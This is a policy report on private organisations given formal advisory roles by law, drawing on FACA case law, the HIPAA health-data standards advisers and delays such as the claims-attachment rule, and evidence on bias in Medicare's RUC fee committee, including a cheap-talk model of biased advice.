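# Private bodies named in law to advise regulators on technology: the precedents and their use for frontier AI

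## Why laws name private advisers, and what powers they give them

A government agency that regulates a technical industry usually knows less about the technology than the companies that build it. It needs their knowledge to write the rules, but they stand to gain or lose money from what it decides. A legislature can respond by funding more engineers inside the agency, by letting officials consult whomever they like, or by naming a private organisation in law and giving it a fixed role in making the rules. American law gives private organisations such a role in electronic health claims, stockbroking, company accounts and the power grid, and European regulators of product safety rely heavily on private standards bodies. In 2026 AI developers and members of the US Congress proposed similar schemes for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

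A *designated body* is any private organisation that a statute, or an agency acting under one, gives a formal role in advising a regulator or drafting its rules. Some are trade associations or professional societies. Others are standards organisations, where staff from competing companies sit on committees with academics, consumer groups and sometimes officials to debate the wording of technical documents.

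Government advisory committees exist for much the same reason. Marchsteiner writes in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, an overview for the Congressional Research Service, that their practical purpose is to let experts and affected parties exchange policy ideas and to give the government recommendations. The difficulty is that the experts are often the affected parties themselves, especially in a young industry with few firms.

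This is why people worry about *capture*, in which a regulator or its adviser serves the regulated industry, or some firms in it, at the public's expense. Capture can happen without bribery. An engineer who has spent a career at one company may sincerely believe that its way of testing a product is right, and an agency with nobody able to check will write that test into a rule. Large firms can also use a committee against smaller rivals by backing a requirement that the large firms already meet and the smaller ones cannot afford.

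### Four degrees of power

Designated bodies differ a good deal in how much they can do. From the weakest power to the strongest:

1. **The agency must consult the body.** The U.S. Congress, in the *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995*, ordered federal agencies to consult private standards bodies about technical standards.
2. **The body recommends and the agency must answer.** The nearest general model is a rule for government committees in the U.S. Code's chapter *Federal Advisory Committees* (2023): after a presidential advisory committee reports publicly, the President has a year to send Congress proposals for action or reasons for inaction.
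3. **The body drafts and the agency approves or remands.** The North American Electric Reliability Corporation drafts reliability standards for the US grid, and a federal commission accepts them or sends them back.
4. **The body drafts and enforces under supervision.** The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes rules for American brokers and punishes those who break them, under the eye of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

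Consultation and recommendation are strictly advisory, because the agency can consider the body's advice and then do something else. Under approve-or-remand power, the agency may accept a proposed rule or return it but may not rewrite it, so the private body controls the wording. An agency that needs a rule soon then has a reason to accept a mediocre one. A self-regulatory organisation (SRO), such as FINRA, is a private body that writes and enforces rules for its own industry under a government agency's supervision, and it can act against a company directly.

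The stronger forms still belong in the comparison because they address the same shortage of knowledge, and a legislature that sets up a new adviser has to choose among them. Formal rank is also a poor guide to influence. If an agency has no staff who can evaluate a recommendation, it may adopt nearly everything its adviser proposes, and the adviser then in effect writes the rules. In the United States, the stronger forms also carry a legal risk under the private nondelegation doctrine, the constitutional rule that a private body may assist an agency but may not hold final governmental power.

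### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

The main American law on outside advice, the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) of 1972, followed two decades of unease about industry committees. The U.S. Supreme Court later recounted that the Justice Department issued guidelines in 1950 because it feared that government-approved meetings of industry leaders would help them restrain competition. A House committee found that agencies often ignored the guidelines, but a 1957 bill to give them legal force failed. In 1962 President Kennedy imposed controls on advisory committees by executive order, and Congress later included most of them in FACA.

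Congress found the committees "frequently a useful and beneficial means" of getting expert advice, but declared that they should only advise and that the responsible official should decide every question. A committee under the act needs a charter. It must announce its meetings and keep detailed minutes, and unless an exemption applies, it must open its meetings to the public and release its papers. A federal officer must chair or attend each meeting and can adjourn it. The membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented", and there must be safeguards to keep the advice from being inappropriately influenced by "the appointing authority or by any special interest". Congress thus recognized that the official who picks the advisers can distort their advice, as an industry can.

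All of this applies only to a committee that a statute, the President or an agency has "established or utilized" to obtain advice. The Supreme Court considered the meaning of "utilized" in *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989). Since 1952 the Justice Department had asked a committee of the American Bar Association (ABA), the national lawyers' organisation, to rate possible federal judges. A legal advocacy group, the Washington Legal Foundation, asked the committee for its reports, minutes and the names under consideration. The committee refused, the foundation sued, and the consumer group Public Citizen joined the case.

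The Justice Department plainly used the ABA committee in the ordinary sense of the word. Justice Brennan, writing for the Court, called "utilize" a "woolly verb" and held that Congress could not have meant it literally, since FACA would then apply to a president who consulted his own party about Cabinet appointments. He looked to Kennedy's executive order, which had covered a private committee only while an agency used it in the same manner as one the government had formed. The ABA committee did not fit that description because lawyers had founded it on their own initiative, it took no federal money, and no agency managed it. Brennan admitted that the question was close. He was swayed by a wish to avoid a constitutional dispute over the President's power to nominate judges, an issue that would not arise in most cases about a regulator's technical adviser.

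The government's current rules, *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025) in the Code of Federal Regulations, nonetheless define a utilized committee in general terms, as one over which the President or an agency exercises "actual management or control". FACA therefore doesn't cover committees that private organisations create and run. It also doesn't cover meetings with existing trade associations that bring views they have already formed, or committees whose work is mainly operational, such as making or carrying out government decisions. Even the committees of the National Academy of Sciences, a leading example of "utilized" groups in Brennan's opinion, are now outside the definition and subject to separate requirements.

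The Federal Advisory Committee Act generally does not cover a private organisation that existed before the law named it and that runs its own affairs. If Congress wants such a body to have balanced membership and open meetings, it must write those requirements into the statute that names the body or rely on the body's own bylaws.

A federal court applied the same distinction in 2026. On 30 January, Judge William Young ruled that the Energy Department had acted unlawfully in assembling its Climate Working Group, according to Bloomberg Government's *Climate Working Group Violated Federal Law, Court Declares* (2026). The administration had used the group's report to argue for overturning the finding that underlies federal limits on greenhouse gases. Groups that only exchange facts with officials are exempt. The judgment, which one of the winning plaintiffs quotes in the Environmental Defense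 Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration's Secret "Climate Working Group" Violated Federal Law* (2026), found that this group was not exempt because it had given substantive advice.

Project Meridian, a Pentagon panel on future weapons, includes Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey, who both lead major defence contractors. In their *Complaint* (2026), filed in November and still unproven, CREW, Public Citizen and POGO allege that the panel has already met at least twice behind closed doors, in breach of FACA. Scott Amey, a critic of the panel, objects in Federal News Network's *Pentagon sued over its Project Meridian advisory committee* (2026) that the department is presenting it as "some kind of contractor-like service". That label matters because the congressional report on FACA's final text, which Brennan quoted, treated organisations with agency contracts as outside the act.

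Courts can also enforce balance, but doing so can leave an agency without a working adviser. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. replaced all 17 members of the committee that recommends vaccine policy. In March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy found that the new committee broke FACA's balance requirement and blocked 13 appointees. Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*, reported on 6 October that the committee had not met since the ruling, more than six months earlier, and had cancelled two meetings. At the appeal hearing the chief judge complained that Murphy had not explained why the law allowed him to block the appointees.

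### Public comment and private standards

FACA governs advisory committees, but agencies make most binding rules through a separate procedure, notice-and-comment rulemaking. The agency publishes a proposal, takes written comments from anyone, and issues a final rule with reasons that address the significant objections. A proposal that came from a private body normally goes through the same steps, so the body's advantage is mostly timing. It reaches officials while they are still drafting, whereas the public sees a text that the agency has already partly settled on.

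Congress went further than consultation on technical standards. The 1995 technology transfer act directs agencies to carry out their policies using *voluntary consensus standards*, which private bodies agree on under open and balanced procedures. These standards bind a company only if a law or contract requires compliance. An agency may use something else where the private standard would be unlawful or impractical, but its head must then send an explanation to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, which summarises the explanations for Congress each year.

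In findings reprinted in the U.S. Code, Congress later declared that private standards had replaced thousands of government ones since the act. This is evidence that agencies adopted private standards widely, but not that those standards protected the public better or worse than the ones they replaced.

Which private bodies qualify is a matter for the Office of Management and Budget's *OMB Circular A-119* (2016), the standing instruction to agencies on the subject. It has five tests:

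- *openness*: interested parties can take part on a non-discriminatory basis, and the procedures are transparent;
- *balance*: a broad range of parties has meaningful involvement, with "no single interest dominating the decision-making";
- *due process*: the body publishes its procedures, gives adequate notice and time to review drafts, shows participants each other's objections and resolves conflicts impartially;
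- *appeals*: anyone with a procedural complaint can get an impartial hearing;
- *consensus*: general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity, after fair consideration of objections.

The agency makes the final decision, and can decline a consensus standard that conflicts with the law or would serve the agency's needs less well than an alternative. OMB advises agencies to scrutinise standards for vocabulary, measurement or testing less closely, where these are mainly empirical, than standards based on less objective factors. This division is sensible. Industry engineers may well be the best people to say how to measure a leak, but how much leakage the public should accept is a different kind of question, and the engineers' employers have an interest in the answer.

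The weakness of the five tests is that they cover only procedure. A committee could pass every one and still produce a standard that suits the firms able to send staff to every meeting. OMB partly acknowledges this by telling agencies to consider whether fees and modes of participation keep out small companies, public interest groups and the general public. It also encourages agency officials to join standards committees and vote as equals. If an agency can spare the staff, it then has people who followed the debate and know what the compromise left out.

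### What a place in the law adds

An organisation may owe its influence to a statute that names it, an agency that chose it, or habit. The ABA committee's influence came from habit. Presidents of both parties asked for its ratings for decades, though no statute required them to. *Standard-Setting and Related Organizations*, a page from the federal Medicare and Medicaid agency (CMS), lists six bodies chosen by an agency. The health secretary has named them to maintain the standards for electronic health transactions and to process requests for changes.

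Being named in a statute gives a private adviser a recognised position that other lobbies lack. It also gives the adviser a claim to be heard, because officials who skip a consultation that Congress ordered have broken the law. Finally, it makes the adviser's role more permanent. The federal rules on advisory committees give a rough idea of the difference, although most designated bodies fall outside them. A committee that an agency sets up on its own authority lapses after two years unless the agency renews it and explains in writing why it is essential, but an agency head cannot abolish a committee that Congress required.

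One disadvantage of naming an organisation in law is that the agency must keep dealing with it until Congress amends the law, even if the technology changes or a few companies come to dominate the organisation. A body that the agency chose is easier to replace, which lets officials correct a mistake but also lets them get rid of an adviser for saying unwelcome things.

### Questions to ask of a designated body

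A public member, meaning a board member with no material tie to the regulated industry, can do little alone against a solid company majority, and even less without a vote. Funding matters nearly as much as membership and voting rights, because a body that depends on voluntary contributions from large firms has to think about keeping that money.

The law may require the agency to listen to the body's advice, to reply in writing, or to accept or return a finished draft, and each duty gives the body a different kind of influence over the result. The body's power also depends on whether the agency can act alone when the body is slow, deadlocked or wrong. If the agency cannot, the body controls the timetable, whatever the statute calls the arrangement.

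The remaining questions are how long rules took to get from first request to legal force and what went wrong, and answering them requires a record of past rules. Delay matters more where the technology changes quickly, because a standard can be out of date before it binds anyone. Failures are informative because a body's charter nearly always commits it to balance and expertise, and only a dispute over a particular rule shows whose view prevailed.

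## Health data standards: the advisers named in the 1996 HIPAA law

*Health Insurance Reform* (2000), a rule issued by the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), estimated that the American health industry was using about 400 formats for electronic insurance claims. Software that could handle them was difficult and expensive to maintain. Congress had tried to fix this with the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), now better known for medical privacy. The act ordered the Secretary of HHS to adopt national standards for claims, payments, eligibility checks and other routine messages between insurers and providers such as doctors and hospitals. It also named four private groups to advise on the standards. One of them, the Workgroup for Electronic Data Interchange (WEDI), has no legal role beyond advising.

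### What section 1172 requires

The main provision is section 1172 of the Social Security Act, which the Social Security Administration reproduces in full in *General Requirements for Adoption of Standards*. It strongly favours private work, normally requiring the Secretary to adopt a standard that an accredited standards organisation has developed, adopted or modified. For billing, that organisation is usually X12, whose volunteer committees write the formats for claims and payments. Health Level Seven (HL7) does the same for clinical records.

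The Secretary may depart from a private standard, but the process is laborious. The replacement must "substantially reduce administrative costs" and go through negotiated rulemaking, in which the agency bargains over the text with the affected parties before proposing it. If no organisation has written anything suitable, the Secretary can adopt a standard without one.

The four groups with a right to be consulted are:

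- the National Uniform Billing Committee, which deals with hospital bills;
- the National Uniform Claim Committee, which deals with doctors' claims;
- WEDI, which an earlier health secretary, Louis Sullivan, formed in 1991 to make the exchange of health data more efficient;
- the American Dental Association.

The standards organisation that develops a standard, rather than the Secretary, usually has to consult the four groups. It must do so while it writes the text, or the Secretary may not adopt the standard. The Secretary must consult the groups directly only on standards from other sources. This brings the advice in early, when changes are easier to make, but the department may receive it only through the standards organisation.

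The law also names a public adviser, the National Committee on Vital and Health Statistics (NCVHS), a panel of outside experts that dates from 1949. Unlike WEDI, it falls under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, as NCVHS's *Charter* confirms. Under Section 1172, the Secretary must "rely on" the committee's recommendations and publish any that concern the adoption of a standard. The section sets no deadline for acting on the advice and doesn't require a reply, though "rely on" sounds stronger than a duty to consider the recommendations.

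In August 2000 the department itself named six bodies to maintain the adopted standards, the Designated Standards Maintenance Organizations (DSMOs). The list appeared in HHS's *Health Insurance Reform* (2000), a companion notice to the department's first rule with the same title. The six were X12, HL7, a pharmacy standards council, the two billing committees and a committee of the dental association. Three of the four statutory advisers, all but WEDI, thus gained a role in maintaining the standards.

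A request for a new or changed standard now goes through roughly these steps:

1. A maintenance organisation receives the request, and its committees draft and vote on a text.
2. The organisation consults the four groups and sends its recommendation to NCVHS.
3. NCVHS holds hearings and writes to the Secretary.
4. The department publishes a proposed rule and takes public comments.
5. The department publishes a final rule.
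6. Insurers and providers comply, generally within 24 months for a new standard. For a modification the Secretary picks the date, at least 180 days ahead.

### Almost 32 years for claims attachments

An attachment is extra paperwork, such as clinical notes or laboratory results, that an insurer may want before it pays a claim. Providers have mostly sent attachments by fax, post or web portal. HIPAA gave HHS 30 months to adopt an electronic standard. HHS published the final rule, *Administrative Simplification; Adoption of Standards for Health Care Claims Attachments Transactions* (2026), in March 2026, and included a history of earlier attempts.

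| Date | What happened | Who had the next move |
|---|---|---|
| May 1998 | The department proposes eight other standards and leaves attachments out | The department |
| February 1999 | HIPAA's deadline passes | The department |
| September 2005 | The department proposes standards for ambulance, laboratory and other records, but later drops them because commenters call them technically immature | Standards organisations |
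| March 2012 | An NCVHS subcommittee advises that it is too early to recommend a standard | NCVHS |
| June 2013 | NCVHS recommends adopting standards by January 2016 | The department |
| July 2016 | NCVHS repeats its advice and reports that updated versions are ready | The department |
| December 2022 | The department proposes a rule | The department |
| March 2026 | The department publishes the final rule | Insurers and providers |
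| May 2028 | Compliance becomes compulsory | |

Waiting was defensible in 2005 and 2012, when the standards were not ready. After 2013 the department was mainly responsible for the delay. It had the committee's advice, and Congress had set a new deadline of January 2014 in the Affordable Care Act of 2010. At the 2016 hearing, every witness who addressed the question said the industry was eager for a standard. The department still took more than six years to propose one and another three to finish it.

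The delay also discouraged private investment. CAQH CORE, an industry group that writes rules for exchanging health data, reported in 2019 that insurers, providers and vendors lacked the direction they needed to settle on even a few electronic methods. The delay was probably expensive for the industry, since the department expects the final rule to save it about $782 million a year, against costs of about $478 million.

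Some of the last three years were spent on a real technical problem. As NCVHS had recommended in 2013, the 2022 proposal also covered prior authorisation, where an insurer approves treatment in advance. Commenters said that the industry had never fully implemented X12's prior authorisation message, known as the 278, and that insurers disagreed on what data it should carry. The proposal might also conflict with a separate federal rule that favoured FHIR, a newer HL7 standard that lets programs exchange health data directly. The department dropped this part of the proposal.

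Public commenters caught a problem in a proposal that followed the official advisers' advice. That is a good reason to keep the comment stage even when a designated body has already vetted a standard, particularly if its advice is nine years old.

The law's wording also caused trouble. The Affordable Care Act called for an attachment standard "consistent with the X12 Version 5010 transaction standards", the version in force in 2010. By 2022 the department wanted to use version 6020, so it had to interpret the phrase as meaning compatible with X12 standards in general. Three months before the final rule, X12 recommended version 8060 of the same two attachment messages, so companies must now build systems for version 6020 even though X12 already wants to replace it.

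### Version 5010, diagnosis codes and operating rules

The first set of standards was late too. HIPAA allowed 18 months, until February 1998. HHS proposed the rule that May, received about 17,000 comments and finished the rule in August 2000. Some commenters objected that 60 days was too short to review thousands of pages of specifications. HHS disagreed, pointing out that many people had requested detailed changes in that time.

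That rule adopted version 4010 of the X12 messages. The department replaced version 4010 with version 5010 in January 2009 and required compliance from January 2012. The law allows a revision every 12 months, yet 5010 was still the mandatory version for the main transactions in 2026.

NCVHS bears some responsibility for this, since in 2023 it advised against adopting newer X12 versions. There was a case for caution, because a regulator would normally want to see test results before adopting a version. X12 (2026) told a WEDI conference in May that it was starting a continuing test programme with version 8060, some months after recommending that version for national use.

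The private and public advisers had little to do with the postponements of ICD-10, a much larger set of codes for diagnoses. The department set the changeover for October 2013 and later moved it to October 2014. Congress then barred it from happening before October 2015, the month it took place. WEDI helped carry out the changeover by running working groups on testing and on translating old codes into new ones, according to its letter to the head of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the agency that administers NCVHS (WEDI, 2025).

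The Affordable Care Act also began requiring a single set of *operating rules* for each transaction, covering business practices that the standard leaves open. Two insurers can use the same X12 format, for example, and still differ in how a provider connects to them or how fast they reply. In 2012 the public committee, NCVHS, recommended that the department choose CAQH, the nonprofit behind CAQH CORE, to write the operating rules for attachments. CAQH CORE wrote them, but NCVHS had not evaluated them by the time of the department's 2022 proposal, which left them out.

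WEDI was wary of the idea. Its incoming chair, an executive at Siemens Medical Solutions, testified to an NCVHS subcommittee in July 2010. Bechtel (2010), in *Statement To Department of Health and Human Services*, warned against extra layers of activity, argued that operating rules must not address the content of the data, and asked the department to reaffirm WEDI's advisory role. Duplicated work was a fair concern, but WEDI, which the law named as an adviser, was also using its access to defend that role.

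Later experience counts against his view on data content. In 2026, dental representatives complained that insurers could leave important benefit details blank in their electronic replies. Such a reply can still be valid, but the dentist's office then has to call the insurer for the missing details. The representatives wanted enforceable requirements, often through operating rules, to prevent this.

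### The idle committee and the request for version 8060

In December 2025, X12 sent NCVHS a recommendation to move X12's compulsory health messages to version 8060, and notified WEDI and the other maintenance organisations. NCVHS could not hold hearings because it was not meeting. WEDI's August letter to the CDC had already referred to the time "when they resume meeting", and the committee did not meet again until April 2026.

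By then the department had replaced every member, as WEDI (2026) reported in March. All 11 new terms began on 30 December 2025, according to NCVHS's *Roster* (2026). The members include professors, compliance consultants, company founders and the head of the national pharmacists' association. None is listed as working for an insurer or a standards organisation. This lowers the risk of a direct conflict of interest but may also leave the committee short of people who know how the messages work.

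Its first meeting was brief by the standards of the old attachment hearings. Two department officials presented a privacy proposal from 2021, and members asked some sensible questions about it. There were no other invited speakers and no public comments. NCVHS's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record three unanimous recommendations the same day:

- that the Secretary adopt the privacy proposal, within existing safeguards;
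- that the department gather information on AI and patient privacy;
- that it ask small, rural and poorly resourced organisations about the difficulty of complying.

The minutes don't mention version 8060. *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update* (Alder, 2026) reported that the department issued the final privacy rule in November, almost six years after first proposing it.

By Public Citizen's count, the department ended 75 of 273 advisory committees in 2025. NCVHS survived, and the CDC has renewed its charter to January 2028. But its place in the law did not make the department convene it or stop officials from replacing all its members at once. A private body like WEDI is much less exposed to these risks because it chooses its own leaders and can meet when it likes.

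The department turned to WEDI for work that NCVHS would once have done. In January 2026 its Medicare and Medicaid agency, CMS, was preparing a survey on version 8060 and asked WEDI for comments, but they decided that WEDI should run a full consultation instead. WEDI's *Federal Policy Consultation Report* (2026) describes a survey with 120 responses, nine written statements and an online hearing with four panels. Anyone, including non-members, could answer the survey or send a statement. The report sets out majority and minority views and deliberately makes no recommendation.

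CMS learned several things that would have been hard to work out from inside a government office:

- Testing each message from sender to receiver is usually the largest cost.
- Many organisations wanted about 24 months after a final rule, and a compliance date other than 1 January.
- Small and rural providers depend on their software vendors, so the vendors' schedules largely set the pace.
- Several organisations were holding back investment because they could not tell whether CMS wanted them to use X12 or FHIR in the long run.

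The last finding is especially useful because it concerns a problem that CMS had created. The consultation was less useful on whether version 8060 is worth its price. Many insurers and providers said they couldn't estimate the return without a clearer account of the benefits. The 120 volunteers were also a small, self-selected sample of the health industry.

CMS held its own listening session in July. WEDI reported that CMS and all six maintenance organisations presented. On 5 November, CMS's *Events and Latest News* listed the session materials and WEDI's report, but no proposed rule. Section 1172 requires the Secretary to rely on the recommendations of NCVHS, and it is unclear how the Secretary would do so if the committee has made none on the subject.

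CMS has meanwhile announced that it won't penalise organisations that use FHIR for prior authorisation instead of the unpopular 278 message. In December 2025 it met WEDI and the maintenance organisations to discuss replacing the 278 altogether. Declining to enforce an outdated standard gives companies quick relief, but they have to rely on a letter that a later administration could withdraw.

### Who is heard through WEDI

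WEDI's members include insurers, providers, software vendors, standards organisations, government agencies and patient groups. Officials from CMS and the federal health technology office sit on its board. WEDI is still active, and its *Regulatory Updates* for autumn 2026 include a survey of readiness for the prior authorisation rules and a report that CMS had requested on a directory of health plans.

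WEDI is a membership association, and its open consultations are separate from its own positions. It explained in a 2026 presentation that it forms those positions at members-only events and that its board then approves the final letter. A small clinic that has not joined can answer a survey but has no part in deciding what WEDI recommends.

The policy committee that planned the 8060 consultation had 17 members. Insurers and their associations held four seats, associations of doctors, dentists, hospitals and medical practices held four, and technology and payment companies held another four. No member came from a patient organisation. An employee of PNC Bank chaired the committee, and WEDI's board chair works for Aetna, a large insurer.

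Cathy Sheppard, the chief executive of X12, was also on the committee, although the consultation was about X12's own proposal. WEDI limited the damage by making no recommendation and basing its survey on a CMS draft. Even so, she should have stood aside, because people who plan a hearing influence who speaks and what questions they answer.

Commercial interests were visible in the answers. Vendors and clearinghouses, the companies that pass claims between providers and insurers, often supported version 8060. They also suggested that intermediaries could translate between old and new versions during the changeover, a service some of them would sell. They may well be right about the technical faults of 5010, which they deal with every day. Hospitals and doctors, who would bear much of the disruption, were more hesitant. WEDI grouped the testimony by type of organisation, so officials can see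 what each group wanted and allow for its interests.

None of this proves capture. Industry groups spent years asking for an attachment standard without getting one, so they plainly had little power over the timetable. They have more power over content, because the Secretary must normally choose from what the standards organisations have written. HHS notes that anyone may join X12 and that X12 publishes its drafts for public comment, but X12's health standards depend on volunteers, and a large insurer can spare staff more easily than a rural clinic can.

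The cost of the documents is another barrier. In 2010 Bechtel asked for low participation and purchase fees, and warned that companies risked breaching copyright when they wrote guides to the standards. HL7 now gives its standards away, but the dental association's procedure codes are proprietary even though federal rules require their use. A company has little choice about buying a standard once it is law. Section 1172 protects the trade secrets of those who must comply with a standard, but it does not require that the standard be free to read.

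## Medicare's fee committee: measured evidence on biased advice

Congress gave WEDI a place in the law, yet its industry waited decades for a standard on claims attachments. By contrast, Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans, takes advice on doctors' fees from a committee that no statute gives a role. For most of the committee's history, Medicare has adopted about nine in ten of its recommendations.

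The American Medical Association (AMA), the main national organisation of doctors, convenes Medicare's fee committee, the Relative Value Scale Update Committee (RUC). Medicare law requires the health secretary to consult organisations representing physicians when adjusting the relative values behind the fees, but doesn't name any. The RUC is therefore a useful comparison for bodies that are named in law. Two economists obtained its records and measured how far its members' interests affect its advice, which hardly anyone has done for other advisers of this kind.

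### How the committee values a service

Since 1992 Medicare has paid doctors by a formula. Each service has separate relative values for the doctor's work, practice expenses such as staff and supplies, and liability insurance. Medicare adjusts each value for local costs, adds them up and multiplies the total by a dollar amount called the conversion factor. The standard factor for 2026 is $33.40, as the trade publication TechTarget reported. Work accounts for about half of the total.

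Medicare sets the conversion factor to keep overall spending within a budget, so a higher value for one service lowers pay for the others, and specialties compete mainly with one another.

Officials cannot easily judge how much harder it is to repair a hernia than to read a scan, so they rely on doctors. *Industry Input in Policymaking* (Chan and Dickstein, 2018) reports that specialty societies held 25 of the RUC's 28 voting seats in 2017, of which 21 were permanent and four rotated. Specialties that mainly perform procedures, such as surgery, had held slightly more seats than the others every year since 1992.

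The committee meets three times a year and reviews 200 to 300 services. It considers every new service, and returns to an old one if the procedure has changed, if Medicare asks, or if the RUC's own screening suggests that the value is wrong. A review goes as follows:

1. One or more specialty societies volunteer to propose a value. Any of 122 societies may do so, but usually only those whose members perform the service take part.
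2. The societies survey some of their own members. Each doctor reads a standard description of a patient, estimates the time needed, and compares the service with a familiar one for mental effort, technical skill and stress.
3. The societies present the results to the RUC with a proposed value, which needs a two-thirds vote. If it fails, a smaller group negotiates with the societies, often downwards, and the RUC votes again.
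4. The RUC sends its recommendation to CMS, which makes the decision.

The doctors who answer the survey know that reporting a longer time can raise their pay. RUC members have some reason to resist an inflated claim, because the money comes out of other specialties' fees. That reason is weaker when they perform many of the same procedures as the doctors making the claim.

Chan and Dickstein, drawing partly on the AMA's own figures, estimate that Medicare has historically accepted about 90% of the values the RUC proposes. Miriam Laugesen and colleagues, in a 2012 study in *Health Affairs*, found a rate of 87% for 1994 to 2010. Neither figure measures the RUC's influence exactly, since the RUC may avoid proposing values it expects CMS to refuse, and CMS may accept a value because it is right.

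CMS does reject some of the RUC's recommendations. The American Urological Association's *CY 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule Summary* describes a case from July 2026, when CMS proposed 0.68 work units for sampling each additional suspicious area during a prostate biopsy instead of the 0.80 the RUC had recommended, a difference of about $4. The survey had put the work at only six minutes. CMS calculated that a value of 0.80 would make the work nearly three times as intense as a related procedure, and it found no comparable service in the RUC's database with so high a value for so little time. It accepted the RUC's work values for the other prostate biopsy codes. CMS could identify the outlier because the RUC's records allow officials to compare services.

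### Why an agency might trust a biased adviser

In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published a model of advice that costs nothing to give and that nobody can check. An adviser knows the state of affairs and sends a message to a decision-maker, who then acts. Suppose the adviser is a medical society and the state is the correct price of a service, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

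The agency wants the price to equal the true value, and its loss is the square of the error. The adviser wants the price to exceed the true value by a bias *b*, and its loss is the square of the distance from that higher price. Both sides know *b*.

If the agency believed every exact figure, an adviser with a bias of 0.05 would report a true value of 0.40 as 0.45. The agency would expect this and subtract 0.05, so the adviser would add 0.10 instead, and so on until exact figures carried no information. Crawford and Sobel showed that vaguer claims can still inform the agency. The adviser reveals only which of several ranges contains the value, the agency sets the price at the middle of that range, and neither can gain by behaving differently.

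The number of ranges, and so of distinct messages, can be at most *N*, the largest whole number that satisfies

2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1

and the agency's expected loss is then

1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3

The first term is the loss if the ranges were equally wide. The second is the extra loss because bias makes them unequal.

With *b* = 0.05, the left side of the condition is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so *N* = 3. The ranges run from 0 to 0.13, from 0.13 to 0.47 and from 0.47 to 1. The lowest is the narrowest because an adviser who wants high prices is more believable when admitting that a value is low. The agency's expected loss is about 0.016. Without advice, it would always set the price at 0.5 and its expected loss would be 1/12, or about 0.083, so the advice removes roughly four-fifths of the loss.

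The agency could do better still by letting the adviser set prices. The adviser would set every price 0.05 too high, for a loss of 0.05², or 0.0025, but would use everything it knew. The economist Wouter Dessein developed this argument in 2002. It means CMS could reasonably accept nearly all of the RUC's recommendations while knowing they were somewhat inflated.

If the adviser is strongly biased, with *b* = 0.3, even two messages would put the left side at 1.2. So *N* = 1, and the adviser can tell the agency nothing believable. Letting the adviser decide would give a loss of 0.3², or 0.09, which is larger than the loss from ignoring the adviser.

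| Adviser's bias | Loss if the agency ignores the adviser | Loss if it listens and then decides | Loss if it hands over the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.09 |

Once the adviser's bias reaches 0.25, an agency would no longer learn anything by asking for advice. It would still do better to let the adviser decide than to ignore the adviser, until the bias reaches about 0.29.

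The model omits several features of real advice. A real agency has to guess an adviser's bias, and it can consult several advisers with opposing interests. It also deals with the same adviser for years, which gives the adviser a reason to protect a reputation for honesty. The model assumes that the adviser already knows the answer, but in practice somebody has to pay for a survey. It also measures the size of errors without considering who gains from them.

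An agency could also delegate only part of the decision by letting the adviser pick any price up to a ceiling. With a bias of 0.3 and a ceiling of 0.7, the expected loss falls to 0.054, lower than for any option in the table at that bias. A legal limit on what an adviser can obtain may therefore make even a badly biased adviser worth using.

Of the things the model leaves out, evidence matters most for Medicare. Chan and Dickstein added it by letting the medical society pay for proof that narrows the range of possible values. A society facing a committee with different interests can't rely on being trusted, so it has more reason to collect proof. A committee that shares the society's interests should therefore receive less evidence that it can check, but a franker account of things that are hard to prove, such as how difficult an operation is.

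### What the committee's records show

Chan and Dickstein (2019), in *Industry Input in Policy Making*, tested these predictions on the RUC's records. Their 2018 version has the detailed figures and covers 4,423 proposals from 1992 to 2013, taken from the database that members use to prepare for votes. They combined the proposals with Medicare claims and the prices private insurers paid.

They measured how closely the interests of a proposing society matched those of the committee. For each specialty, they calculated what share of its activity each of 11,252 procedure codes represented. Two specialties with the same shares would gain or lose equally from any change in prices, so *affiliation* is defined as the closeness of their lists of shares, measured as the straight-line distance between the lists with a minus sign in front. For each proposal, they took every RUC member's affiliation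 with the nearest proposing specialty and averaged over the members.

This captures alliances that a count of seats would miss. A hand surgeon who never operates on spines may still support the orthopaedic surgeons' price for a spinal operation, because the two specialties share other work.

Specialties close to the committee might do harder work, which would justify higher prices. To account for this, Chan and Dickstein compared services that the RUC had valued at the same meeting and that the same mix of specialties performed. Among these services, affiliation differed mostly because different eligible societies had joined the proposals. As many as a dozen specialties may be eligible for a typical service, yet 98% of proposals involved five or fewer, partly because a society needs money and staff to run a survey and send representatives. Chan and Dickstein found no sign that societies waited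 for friendlier meetings.

The study found that raising affiliation by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between proposals, raised the recommended price by 10%. Moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile raised it by 17%. This is strong evidence of bias, though weaker than an experiment would give, because societies chose whether to take part. The study estimates that unrecorded differences between services would have to matter 3.9 times as much as the recorded ones to account for the whole result.

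If every proposal had the same affiliation, about 1.9% of doctors' revenue would move between specialties, equal to $1.3 billion a year in Medicare spending, or $8.9 billion if private insurers changed their prices in proportion. Emergency medicine, which bills under codes that few other specialties use, would gain 17%, while infectious disease specialists would lose 5.8%.

Critics of the RUC often call for more seats for primary care. Chan and Dickstein simulated a committee with seats in proportion to the number of doctors in each specialty. Internal medicine would go from an average of 1.5 seats to four, but its revenue would rise by less than 1%. Internal medicine already benefits from the committee's bias, because surgeons also bill for ordinary office visits and want them to pay well. However, the conference paper *Specialist Interests and Medicare Reimbursement* linked a year in a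 rotating seat to an increase of 3 to 5%, so seats may matter more for some specialties than the simulation implies. A law that requires a "balanced" committee should still cover how members earn their money as well as which groups they represent.

The results matched the prediction about evidence fairly well. When affiliation was one standard deviation higher, each society surveyed 33% fewer doctors and received 41% fewer responses. The difference in responses was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the number of societies on a proposal.

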